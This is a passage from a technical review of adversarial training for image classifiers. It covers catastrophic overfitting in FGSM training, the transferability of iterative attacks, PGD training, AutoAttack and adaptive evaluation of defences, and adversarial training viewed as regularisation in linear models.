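Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss that grows as gradient alignment falls. It prevented collapse on CIFAR-10 at budgets as large as 32/255, but training took about three times as long as with plain FGSM. Many later methods need less compute. *SORA* (2026) sorts them into those that add randomness to the attack, those that add a penalty to the loss, and those that adapt the step size during training.

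Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compared more than twenty such methods with the same network and training schedule. On CIFAR-10, the best one-step methods reached about 50% accuracy under AutoAttack. PGD training with averaged weights reached 50.49% but took two to three times as long. The one-step methods were less dependable. One averaged 32.46% over three runs with a standard deviation of 25 points, which suggests that training collapsed in some runs. The best one-step method on CIFAR-10 scored 50.10% there but only 14.41% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. PGD training with averaged weights scored 26.90% on CIFAR-100.

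*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) gives the most detailed record of a collapse. Pan saved a network's weights every 100 batches during FGSM training. Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. In finer recordings, the fall took about 75 batches, roughly a fifth of an epoch. The directions of the training attack and PGD had begun to diverge 200 to 300 batches earlier, which is too short a warning for anyone who checks once per epoch.

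Pan also asked why training does not repair the damage. The training program kept a running average of recent weights, and this average stayed robust throughout the collapse. Pan measured the training loss and robustness along a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. The loss changed by at most 7.5%, while the network lost 69% to 77% of its robustness. Minimising the loss therefore does almost nothing to push the weights back towards the robust average. A short iterative attack also failed to reveal the collapse, as accuracy under three steps of 2/255 appeared to rise to 86%.

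Pan's remedy is to check robustness after every epoch and, if it has dropped by more than 8 percentage points, reset the weights to their average. Combined with a one-step method that penalises differences between the outputs for clean and altered images, this gave 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, with no collapse in four runs. Without the resets, two of four runs collapsed. By Pan's calculation, zero collapses in four runs is still compatible with a collapse rate as high as 53%. The resets also failed to rescue plain FGSM training, because the averaged weights eventually drift too.

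Other recent papers describe the collapse in different terms:

- *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that the network almost completely forgets features that several classes share.
- *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) links the collapse to gradients that concentrate on a few pixels. A one-step attack designed around this idea reached 49.62% under AutoAttack, while the same recipe with an FGSM step collapsed in one of three runs.
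- *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares it to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that triggers a particular output. On this view the network overfits to the FGSM perturbation as a trigger, which is close to the idea of label leaking.

These accounts could all be true of the same event. Pan's measurements add a reason why the network stays collapsed, which descriptions of its features or gradients do not provide.

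### Do iterative attacks transfer?

Iterative attacks were much stronger than FGSM on the network they targeted, but in 2016 experiments they transferred less well to other networks. Kurakin and colleagues computed adversarial versions of 1,000 images on one Inception v3 network, with a perturbation budget of 16, and tested them on another trained from different random starting weights. They measured the transfer rate only on images that the first network classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it.

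| Attack | Error on the first network | Transfer rate | Error on the second network, all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 65% | 56% | 52% |
| Basic iterative | 78% | 46% | 51% |
| Iterative least-likely-class | 100% | 13% | 32% |

The least-likely-class attack was the strongest in the white-box setting but the weakest when transferred. It raised the second network's error by only about ten points above the roughly 22% that an ordinary Inception v3 has on clean images. The basic method had a lower transfer rate than FGSM, but it fooled the first network more often, and the two caused nearly the same error on the second network over all images.

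Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterative attacks overfit to the weights of the network they are computed on. They concluded that the attacks' poor transfer to other networks gives some indirect protection against attackers who lack access to the target.

That protection did not last. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, changed the iterative attack so that each step follows a running total of past gradients instead of the latest one:

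gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓL / ‖∇ₓL‖₁,  xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

The number μ sets how much of the earlier total to keep, and dividing by ‖∇ₓL‖₁, the sum of the gradient's absolute values, gives every step equal weight. The total smooths out changes of direction specific to one point on one network's loss surface. Inception v4 misclassified 28.2% of the FGSM examples computed on Inception v3, 22.8% of those from the plain iterative attack and 48.8% of those from the momentum attack. The momentum attack still succeeded every time on Inception v3 itself, so the attacker no longer had to choose between strength on the original network and transfer to another.

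In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested dozens of later attacks with a budget of 16/255. They computed the adversarial examples on a ResNet-50 and tried them on seven other ordinary networks and five defences. The last column of the table gives the average error rate over those twelve targets.

| Attack | Error on the ResNet-50 | Average error on the other targets |
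|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 28.7% |
| Plain iterative FGSM | 99.6% | 21.7% |
| Iterative with momentum | 99.9% | 33.1% |
| Best attack that changes how the gradient is computed | 99.3% | 75.7% |
| Best attack that transforms the input | 99.8% | 90.4% |

The 2016 finding still holds for the plain iterative attack, which transfers worse than FGSM, but not for iterative attacks in general. The most transferable ones average gradients over nearby points or over many transformed copies of the image, which favours perturbations that do not depend on one network's details. One of the five defences, an adversarially trained network, had an error rate of 40.0% under FGSM, higher than that of five of the seven ordinary networks. Under the strongest attack, its error rate rose only to 60.9%, while that of every ordinary network exceeded 90%.

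## How robust are networks trained on iterative attacks, and which tests can be trusted?

Mądry and colleagues replaced the one-step FGSM attack in adversarial training with PGD. Their CIFAR-10 network had 45.8% accuracy under a 20-step attack, whereas the same design trained on FGSM had 0%. Later attacks have lowered the 45.8% figure by less than two percentage points. Many other defences had higher reported accuracy, but better attacks later removed most of it, so a robustness figure means little unless we know how good the attack was.

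### PGD adversarial training

On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8 levels, one training update goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of images and add a random number between −8 and 8 to each pixel value.
2. Hold the weights fixed and take seven PGD steps of 2 levels each.
3. Run the attacked images through the network and compute the loss for their true labels.
4. Compute the gradient of this loss with respect to the weights and move the weights a little against it.

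One random start per image is enough, because the attack starts from a new point on the next pass through the data. Each update needs seven gradients for the attack and one for the weights, so training takes roughly eight times as much computation as standard training. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used 40 attack steps of size 0.01 and a budget of 0.3.

### Why the update makes sense

Danskin's theorem says when step 4 may treat the attacked image as fixed. Let φ(θ) be the worst-case loss on one image:

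φ(θ) = max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y)

Suppose that the gradient of L with respect to the weights exists and varies continuously, and that a single change δ* gives the highest loss. Then

∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y)

The right-hand side is the gradient that step 4 computes. A small change in the weights also shifts the worst δ, but this shift has almost no effect on the loss because the loss is at its maximum over δ. For example, a model with one weight θ and one pixel change δ, both between −1 and 1, might have the loss L = 2θδ − δ². The worst change is δ = θ, which gives a worst-case loss of θ² with slope 2θ. Holding δ fixed and differentiating L with respect to θ gives 2δ, which is also 2θ.

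A neural network's loss violates the first condition because it has kinks, which come from common layers that replace negative values with zero or keep only the largest of several values. Mądry and colleagues argue that this hardly matters because training almost never lands exactly on a kink.

A more serious problem is that PGD may find only a local maximum. One reply is that this point is still the true maximum within some smaller region, so the theorem holds for an attacker confined to that region. The update then lowers the loss at the example PGD found, but it may not lower the loss at a worse example elsewhere.

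Several changes to the input may also tie for the highest loss. The paper proves that moving the weights along the gradient at one of them raises the worst-case loss, but with ties, moving against that gradient may not lower it. Suppose two tied changes give losses of 2u + v and v − u, for weights u and v that both start at 0. The gradient of the first loss is (2, 1). A step of 0.1 against it gives u = −0.2 and v = −0.1. The first loss falls to −0.5, but the second rises to 0.1, so the worst-case loss has risen. Lowering v alone would have reduced both. Exact ties are rare, but PGD finds many distant maxima with similar losses, and a real weight update is large enough for near ties to matter.

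### The first results

The table gives the accuracy of the two PGD-trained networks under increasingly strong white-box attacks. The AutoAttack figures come from Croce and Hein, who tested the released networks three years later.

| Dataset and budget | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | None | 98.8% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | FGSM | 95.6% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | PGD, 100 steps | 91.8% |
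| MNIST, 0.3 | PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 90.4% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 89.3% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | AutoAttack | 88.50% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | None | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | FGSM | 56.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AutoAttack | 44.04% |

With ordinary training, the same CIFAR-10 architecture had 3.5% accuracy against a 20-step attack. Transferred examples reduced the PGD-trained network's accuracy much less than white-box examples did. Its accuracy was 64.2% on seven-step PGD examples computed on a separately PGD-trained copy, and 86.0% on examples from an ordinarily trained copy, which is close to its clean accuracy.

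Mądry and colleagues could see part of how the MNIST network resisted attack because the network was small. Its first layer had 32 filters but used only three, each with a single non-zero weight. Such a filter acts as a threshold, outputting zero for every pixel below a cut-off. If a dark pixel is more than ε below the cut-off, no permitted change to it affects that filter's output. They also built thresholds and similar features into networks by hand, without adversarial training, but PGD fooled these networks on every test image. Photographs use the whole range of brightness, so thresholds would discard much of the information a classifier needs, which may be one reason why CIFAR-10 is harder.

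The protection is also specific to the attack limit used in training. On MNIST, accuracy fell sharply soon after the limit exceeded 0.3. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes adversarial training as empirically robust, but says this robustness does not carry over to other threat models.

### Why did the 2016 ImageNet attempt fail?

A year earlier, Kurakin and colleagues had trained an ImageNet network on iterative examples and gained no robustness. Mądry and colleagues noted the contrast but did not explain it. The two studies used different data and networks, and only the 2016 study mixed clean and adversarial images in its batches.

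Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, showed that including clean images in adversarial training can make a network much less robust. They trained 152-layer networks on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 16 levels, and tested them with 2,000 PGD steps towards a randomly chosen wrong class. A network trained only on adversarial images classified 39.2% of the attacked images correctly. Adding an equal number of clean images to the training reduced this to 20.9%.

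They traced the loss to batch normalisation, a layer that rescales values using their mean and variance over the current batch. In testing, the layer instead uses averages of these statistics recorded during training. Clean and adversarial images have clearly different means and variances, so averages taken over both describe neither well. Giving each kind of image its own normalisation layers restored accuracy to 38.3%. Group normalisation, which computes its statistics separately for each image, gave 39.0%.

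The damage depended on how many steps the training attack took:

| Steps in training attack | Adversarial images only | Mixed, shared normalisation | Mixed, separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 39.2% | 20.9% | 38.3% |
| 20 | 38.2% | 13.6% | 34.1% |
| 10 | 36.8% | 3.2% | 32.8% |
| 5 | 35.9% | about 0% | 31.2% |

Shared normalisation therefore removed nearly all robustness only when the training attack was short. This fits the 2016 failure, because Inception v3 uses batch normalisation and Kurakin and colleagues trained on mixed batches. It is probably not the whole explanation, because Xie and Yuille found no such problem with a budget of 8, and the 2016 training drew small budgets more often than large ones. Xie and Yuille did not repeat the 2016 experiment.

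Their tests also show that a short attack can overstate robustness. One network was trained on mixed batches of clean and adversarial images, using a ten-step attack and a penalty for giving different output scores to the clean and attacked versions of an image. Its accuracy was 47.3% under ten PGD steps but 3.3% under 2,000. Changing the optimiser and learning rate made little difference, but training with 30 steps raised accuracy under the 2,000-step attack to 23.0%. For networks trained only on adversarial images, accuracy levelled off as the test attack grew longer.

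### How many steps does training need?

Adversarial training can often use an attack with few steps, even though testing may need many. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (Wang and Zhang, 2018) compared training on CIFAR-10 with the usual seven steps of 2 pixel levels and with two steps of 8. Under a 100-step attack, the seven-step network was 47.2% accurate and the two-step network 46.2%.

Training with two attack steps is not always enough. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports a larger gap between two-step and seven-step training on CIFAR-100. Accuracy under a 100-step attack was 16.50% after two-step training and 22.52% after seven-step training.

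"Free" adversarial training avoids almost all the extra computation that iterative attacks add to training. One backward pass through a network can give the gradients for both the weights and the pixels, so the method updates the weights and the perturbation at the same time. It repeats this m times on each batch, so that the perturbation builds up over several steps, and then starts the next batch from that perturbation. To keep the total computation constant, it divides the number of passes through the data by m.

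With m = 8, free training on CIFAR-10 took 785 minutes, compared with 780 for ordinary training and 5,418 for seven-step PGD training. Under a 100-step attack, the free network scored slightly higher than the PGD-trained one, 46.19% to 45.29%. Under AutoAttack, however, Croce and Hein measured 41.47% for the free network and 44.04% for the PGD-trained one. Free training is still worthwhile for the time it saves, but the 100-step attack did not reveal the loss of robustness.

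### Defences that obstruct the gradient

An iterative attack is usually the strongest test when the gradient is informative and the attack has converged. Some defences make the gradient uninformative by design. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, all of which claimed white-box robustness. Seven relied on what it calls obfuscated gradients. Its attacks broke six of those seven completely and the other partly.

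Thermometer encoding, for example, rewrites each pixel value as a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The row changes in jumps, which leaves the attacker without a useful slope. Athalye and colleagues sent the image forward through the real encoder, but used a smooth approximation of it when computing the gradient. For a defence that first cleans up the image with some function g, the approximation can be even simpler. Since g(x) is close to x, the attacker can act as if g did nothing on the way back:

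∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

The designers had combined thermometer encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. The new attack reduced the accuracy to 30%, below the 47% that PGD training achieved without the encoding. The network had been trained against a weaker attack designed for the encoding, so it had not learned to resist a stronger one.

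Another defence randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it. A single gradient then reflects only one random choice, and the next choice may undo the attack. The remedy is to average over many choices t:

∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] ≈ (1/n) · Σ ∇ₓ f(tᵢ(x))

The designers had dismissed an attack over so many random choices as computationally impossible. It reduced accuracy on ImageNet from 32.8% to zero.

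Very long computations cause the third kind of obstruction. PixelDefend used a generative model to move each image towards more probable pixel values before classification, and differentiating through the whole process shrinks the gradient towards zero. Athalye and colleagues used the backward approximation again and reduced accuracy from the reported 46% to 9%.

The two defences that did not obstruct the gradient both used adversarial training. One was PGD training, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce its accuracy below the claimed level. The other trained partly on iterative adversarial examples from an earlier network. Its claimed accuracy was only 16% at a budget of 0.015, while PGD training gives over 70% at the same budget.

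### AutoAttack

PGD can fail because of its step size or loss, even when nothing deliberately obstructs it. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack so that users don't have to choose these settings for each network. It runs four attacks and counts an image as correctly classified only if the network classifies it correctly under all four.

Two of the four attacks are versions of Auto-PGD, each with 100 steps. The step size starts at 2ε, large enough to cross the permitted range. The attack first checks its progress after 22 steps and then at shorter intervals. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the last check left the step size unchanged and the best loss has not improved since.

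One version uses the cross-entropy loss. The other uses the difference-of-logits ratio, or DLR, where logits are the network's output scores before it turns them into probabilities:

DLR = −(true label's score − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

If the true label scores 10 and the next two labels score 7 and 4, the DLR is −3/6, or −0.5. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves the DLR unchanged, so large scores cannot stall the attack as they can with the cross-entropy loss. The DLR turns positive when the network makes a mistake. AutoAttack uses a variant that targets nine wrong classes in turn.

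The third attack, FAB, uses gradients to search for the smallest change to the input that alters the prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes and keeps those that help the attack. It uses no gradients, so misleading gradients do not affect it.

The table shows why the mixture matters. It includes the two PGD-trained networks and three other CIFAR-10 defences, all tested with perturbations of about 8/255. Wang and Zhang's defence uses one attack step in training and also alters the labels. K-winners-take-all keeps only the largest values in each layer, so small changes to the image make the output jump. Pang and colleagues' 2020 defence changes the training loss.

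| Network | Designers' figure | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, MNIST | 89.3% | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% |
| PGD training, CIFAR-10 | 45.8% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Wang and Zhang | 58.6% | 59.09% | 33.61% | 31.19% | 64.22% | 29.35% |
| K-winners-take-all | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
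| Pang and colleagues | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |

On the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, the three gradient-based attacks give results within half a point of each other. On the three other defences, the gap between the best and worst attack is at least 33 points. Wang and Zhang argued that small gradients make a network robust, and designed their training to produce them. The drop from 59.09% to 33.61% when the attack uses a different loss suggests that the small gradients mostly obstructed the cross-entropy attack.

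On the MNIST network, random search did better than any gradient attack, possibly because the network's first layer applies thresholds to the pixels. The gradient is zero for a pixel below the threshold, so it doesn't show that a larger change would have an effect.

For 48 of 49 networks without random components, AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the designers had reported. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. For the remaining network, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher, and the designers had used an attack with 180 restarts that needed far more computation.

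AutoAttack's figure is still only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Gowal and colleagues had already reduced the accuracy of the PGD-trained MNIST network to 88.36% with their one-class-at-a-time attack, slightly below AutoAttack's 88.50%. For another MNIST network, AutoAttack gave 93.96% and a mathematical proof guarantees at least 93.32%, so AutoAttack's figure is at most 0.64 points too high. Few networks have such a proof.

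Running only part of AutoAttack can still give badly wrong results. In *Does simple trump complex?*, Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025) trained CIFAR-10 networks to keep images far from the boundary between classes. One network scored 49.26% under Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss but 0.13% under the full AutoAttack. Another, trained with a more elaborate method, scored 33.52% and 33.24% on the same tests, so the single attack ranked the first network higher even though it had almost no robustness.

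This is probably because the training method estimated an image's distance from the boundary as a difference in scores divided by a gradient, but treated the gradient as a constant when updating the weights. A network could then appear to increase the distance by scaling up all its scores, which weakens a cross-entropy attack without moving the boundary. Brooks and colleagues suspect that the other method did better because it calculated these updates more accurately.

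### Attacks adapted to each defence

An adaptive attack is designed after the defence is complete, using knowledge of how it works. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) explains that standard attacks are not enough because researchers developed and tuned them on earlier defences, so they may work poorly on a new one. The evaluator has to ask why the new defence might stop existing attacks, and then change the attack accordingly.

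By 2020, nearly all new defences came with some kind of adaptive test. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and broke all of them, using no new techniques and simpler attacks than those in the original papers. The original papers often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

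Another mistake in some of the original tests was to maximise a loss whose highest possible value did not guarantee that the attack had fooled the defence. More steps or restarts could not fix this. Tramèr and colleagues also found that many defences that their designers had combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone, as had happened with thermometer encoding.

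They conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy worked on all thirteen defences. Croce and Hein aim only for a minimum test that every new defence should face. At least three defences appear in both studies. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of k-winners-take-all from 52.4% to 18.50% and that of one version of Pang and colleagues' defence from 31.4% to zero. A third defence, ME-Net, randomly deletes pixels and reconstructs the image. The accuracy of an adversarially trained ME-Net fell from 52.8% to 26.3% under a version of AutoAttack that averages gradients over the randomness. An automatic test would thus have exposed weaknesses in all three without any study of how they worked. However, some of the other ten defences try to detect and reject adversarial images, and AutoAttack does not test defences of that kind.

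Later work has also automated the choice of attacks. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes a program that builds its own combination of the kinds of attack in AutoAttack. This combination can be better than one chosen by hand, but it is still limited to known attacks. Because stronger attacks may exist, the RobustBench leaderboard lists the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each network beside its AutoAttack result.

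Researchers still disagree about what counts as adaptive. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) reports that correcting one line of code broke Sabre, a published defence. Sabre's designers replied that they had used "adaptive" to mean choosing the most effective existing attack for each image, and that attacks designed specifically against Sabre were outside their paper's scope. That definition excludes the attacks that broke all thirteen defences in 2020.

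### Signs of a faulty evaluation

A single successful attack refutes a claim of robustness, but failed attacks cannot prove the claim, however many are tried. Some results are signs that an attack is not working properly. Athalye and colleagues list the first five signs below, and the sixth follows from Xie and Yuille's experiments.

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one. An iterative attack has the same budget and more information, so it has probably become stuck. Sabre's designers replied that iterative attacks would do better only if they stopped changing an image once the network misclassified it. But an attack that undoes its own successes is itself faulty, and keeping the best image found so far corrects this.
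- Transferred examples do better than white-box ones. A white-box attacker could use the same transferred examples, so the white-box result should be at least as strong. Thermometer encoding showed this sign in its designers' own tests, with 80% accuracy under their white-box attack and 67% on transferred examples.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses. Random search is normally very inefficient. As Carlini and colleagues point out, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure that occurs once in a billion. If sampling succeeds where the gradient does not, the gradient is misleading.
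- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful. Every change allowed under the smaller budget is still allowed under the larger one, so accuracy should not rise, and it should fall clearly when the budget grows a lot.
- An attack with an unlimited budget does not reduce accuracy to zero. The attacker could replace the image with one from another class. Even a budget of 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, allows the attacker to turn every image the same uniform grey, which leaves the classifier nothing to distinguish them by. Mądry and colleagues point to an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7.
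- Accuracy keeps falling as the attack takes more steps. The attack has not converged, so the last figure is still too high. The evaluator should add steps until accuracy levels off and then try new starting points and another loss, because an attack can also level off when it is stuck.

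## In what sense is adversarial training a regulariser?

Kurakin and colleagues suggested that regularisation might explain the small loss of clean accuracy in their 2016 ImageNet network. For a linear classifier, training on worst-case inputs is exactly equivalent to training on clean inputs with a penalty on large weights. The penalty is inside the loss, so its effect fades for examples that the model classifies correctly by a wide margin. For deep networks the equivalence is mostly approximate, and the penalty applies to how steeply the loss or the output changes around each training image.

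### The linear case

A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, w·x. The true label y is either +1 or −1, and the classifier predicts the sign of the score. The margin, y(w·x), is positive when the prediction is correct. The logistic loss, which is the cross-entropy loss for two classes, is log(1 + e^(−margin)).

FGSM, the strongest ℓ∞ attack on such a classifier, moves every input value by ε in whichever direction lowers the margin. The margin then falls by ε|w₁| + ε|w₂| + …, which is ε times the L1 norm of the weights, ‖w‖₁. Since the logistic loss always rises as the margin falls, the worst-case loss is

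log(1 + exp(−y(w·x) + ε‖w‖₁))

Goodfellow and colleagues derived this formula in 2014. It removes the inner maximisation from the min-max objective, so the developer does not need to run an attack. In *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023) proved the same kind of formula for convex losses in general.

Take w = (2, −1, 0.5), x = (1, 0.5, 1) and y = +1. The margin is 2 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.0 and the loss is 0.127. The absolute weights add up to 3.5, so an attacker with ε = 0.1 can lower the margin by up to 0.35. The worst input is (0.9, 0.6, 0.9), where the margin is 1.65 and the loss is 0.176.

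### How this differs from an L1 penalty

An ordinary L1 penalty adds λ‖w‖₁ to the loss, where the developer chooses the constant λ. The table compares the two on the example above as all three weights grow or shrink together.

| Weights | Clean loss | Clean loss + 0.1‖w‖₁ | Attacked loss, ε = 0.1 | Attacked loss, ε = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halved | 0.313 | 0.488 | 0.363 | 0.812 |
| Original | 0.127 | 0.477 | 0.176 | 0.943 |
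| Doubled | 0.018 | 0.718 | 0.036 | 1.241 |
| Quadrupled | 0.000 | 1.400 | 0.001 | 1.953 |

With the ordinary penalty, the total loss is lowest when the weights are about 78% of their original size. Under attack with ε = 0.1, the loss keeps falling as the weights grow, so it doesn't limit their growth. With ε = 0.7, any increase in the weights raises the loss.

The two budgets lie on either side of 2.0/3.5, or about 0.57, the smallest ℓ∞ change that brings the input to the decision boundary. Scaling up the weights leaves this threshold unchanged but magnifies the attacked margin, which is positive for budgets below the threshold and negative for budgets above it. Over a whole training set, the weights stop growing when further growth would raise the loss on the examples the attacker can still flip by as much as it lowers the loss on the others.

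The slope of the loss shows how quickly the penalty fades as the weights grow. Adversarial training pulls each weight towards zero with a force of ε times the probability the model assigns to the wrong label under attack. In the example with ε = 0.1, that probability is 0.161, so the penalty acts like an L1 penalty with a coefficient of 0.016. Doubling the weights lowers the probability to 0.036 and the coefficient to 0.0036.

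Goodfellow and colleagues drew two conclusions from the formula. First, L1 weight decay is more pessimistic than adversarial training because it keeps penalising the weights even when the margins are good. Second, if a model cannot achieve good margins, the adversarial penalty never fades, so adversarial training makes underfitting worse. This is one reason to expect adversarial training to harm small networks more.

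With more than two classes, weight decay overestimates the damage an attacker can do even more. It penalises the weights for each class as if the attacker could exploit them separately, although a single perturbation can rarely do the most harm to every class score at once. In their MNIST experiments, Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks successfully on adversarial examples with ε = 0.25. When they applied L1 weight decay to the first layer instead, even a coefficient of 0.0025 was too large, and training error stayed above 5%. Smaller coefficients allowed the network to learn but gave no regularisation benefit.

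Random noise is a poor substitute for an attack in training because its effects mostly cancel out. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on images with every pixel randomly changed by +ε or −ε, its error rate on FGSM examples was 86.2%, hardly better than the 89.4% of a network with ordinary training.

### The penalty depends on the attacker's limit

The ℓ1 norm appears because the limit applies to each input value separately. If the limit is instead on the perturbation's straight-line length, its ℓ2 norm, the margin falls by ε times the ℓ2 norm of the weights. In general, the penalty uses the dual of the attacker's norm. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, give the matching condition that, for an attack to succeed, ε times the dual norm of the weights must be at least as large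 as the absolute score. They therefore recommend regularising with the norm dual to that of the expected attack.

An older experiment fits this advice. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) returned to the task of telling 3s from 7s with logistic regression, using weight decay instead of adversarial training. With both models at about 4% error on clean images, the one with L1 decay misclassified 43% of FGSM examples and the one with L2 decay 64%. FGSM is an ℓ∞ attack, and L1 is the dual of the ℓ∞ norm.

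But the dual norm can overstate the danger. Vilucchio and colleagues consider a case where the true labels also come from a linear rule. Some perturbations within the budget change the true score as well as the model's, so a changed prediction may still be correct. An attacker who must keep the true score unchanged can exploit only the part of the model's weights that is not aligned with the true weights. Penalising the full norm also shrinks the part the model has learned correctly.

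### Support vector machines and linear regression

Statisticians had linked robustness to regularisation before anyone used the term "adversarial example" for images. A support vector machine, or SVM, is a linear classifier that minimises the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin), usually with a penalty on the weights. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that this penalty is exactly equivalent to an attacker with a single budget c for the whole training set:

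worst-case total hinge loss = clean total hinge loss + c‖w‖

The sizes of all the perturbations must add up to at most c, and ‖w‖ is again the dual norm. The hinge loss never rises faster than the margin falls, so each unit of perturbation can raise the loss by at most ‖w‖. On a misclassified example the loss rises exactly as fast as the margin falls, so the attacker can raise the total loss by c‖w‖ by applying the whole perturbation to that example. The theorem assumes that no linear classifier separates the training data perfectly, so at least one example is misclassified whatever the weights are.

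Adversarial training gives each example its own budget, so with 50,000 training images the attacker's total budget is 50,000 times as large as if all the images shared one. For the hinge loss, the effective regularisation coefficient is c times the number of examples whose margin is below 1 after the attack. This coefficient can be very large early in training and fall to zero later, whereas in a standard SVM it is fixed.

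Xu and colleagues also used robustness to explain why regularised SVMs do well on new data. They paired test examples with training examples that have the same label and lie within a distance c. The paired test examples are slightly perturbed copies of training examples, so the worst-case training loss bounds their loss. As the samples grow, the share of examples without a partner goes to zero.

This argument connects robustness directly to the gap between training and test error, which a regulariser is meant to shrink. But it holds only if there is enough data to fill the input space with examples no more than c apart. Even a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, and no dataset could fill such a space at a useful resolution.

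The SVM result extends to kernel methods, which compute a fixed set of non-linear features and then apply a linear classifier to them. In the theorem, the attacker perturbs these features instead of the original input. With some common kernels, the features always separate the training data, so the penalty is only an upper bound on what the attacker can gain.

In linear regression, which predicts a number instead of a class, adversarial training can behave quite differently from a standard penalty. The attacker increases each error by ε‖w‖, so Ribeiro and colleagues minimise the average of

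(|y − w·x| + ε‖w‖)²

When a model has more weights than training examples, many choices of weights usually fit the training data exactly. The one with the smallest norm is the minimum-norm interpolating solution. Ribeiro and colleagues proved that this solution minimises the adversarial loss for every budget above zero up to a threshold, and for no larger budget. The threshold is 1/(n · max|αᵢ|), where n is the number of examples and the αᵢ, one per example, solve a related optimisation problem that depends only on the data.

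A case with one training example shows why there is a threshold. Let the target be 1 and the input have length 1, and let the prediction be a, which is also the length of the best weights that produce it. For a between 0 and 1, the square root of the adversarial loss is

(1 − a) + εa

This is a straight line, so the minimum is always at one end. If ε is below 1, the best choice is a = 1, which fits the example exactly. If ε is above 1, the best choice is a = 0, and the prediction no longer depends on the input. Ridge regression, which adds λ times the squared length of the weights to the squared error, gives a = 1/(1 + λ) instead, so any positive λ moves its prediction away from the target.

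Below the threshold, adversarial training still lets the model fit every training example exactly, including any noise in the targets, so it regularises only by choosing among the exact fits. In simulations with 60 examples and 200 features, Ribeiro and colleagues saw the training error drop abruptly to zero at the predicted budget, but fall gradually with the standard penalties.

With larger budgets, adversarial training behaves more like familiar regularisation methods. On a dataset of 442 diabetes patients with ten variables each, ℓ∞ adversarial training gave nearly the same weights as the Lasso, which is linear regression with an L1 penalty. Ribeiro and colleagues proved the two equivalent when the targets are positive, the inputs are centred and the weights are sufficiently small, and approximately equivalent when the inputs have a symmetric distribution. ℓ2 adversarial training resembles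 ridge regression in the same way. A large enough budget sets every weight to zero.

Expanding the square gives the term 2ε‖w‖ · |y − w·x|, so the penalty, unlike the Lasso's, is stronger when the errors are larger. The standard guarantee for the Lasso requires choosing λ according to how noisy the targets are. The corresponding guarantee for adversarial training allows a budget ε that does not depend on the noise level, because the penalty already grows with the errors.

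### Penalties in deep networks

A deep network has no single set of weights that multiplies the input, but the linear approximation behind FGSM gives a similar penalty, with the gradient of the loss in place of the weights:

worst-case loss ≈ L(θ, x, y) + ε‖∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)‖₁

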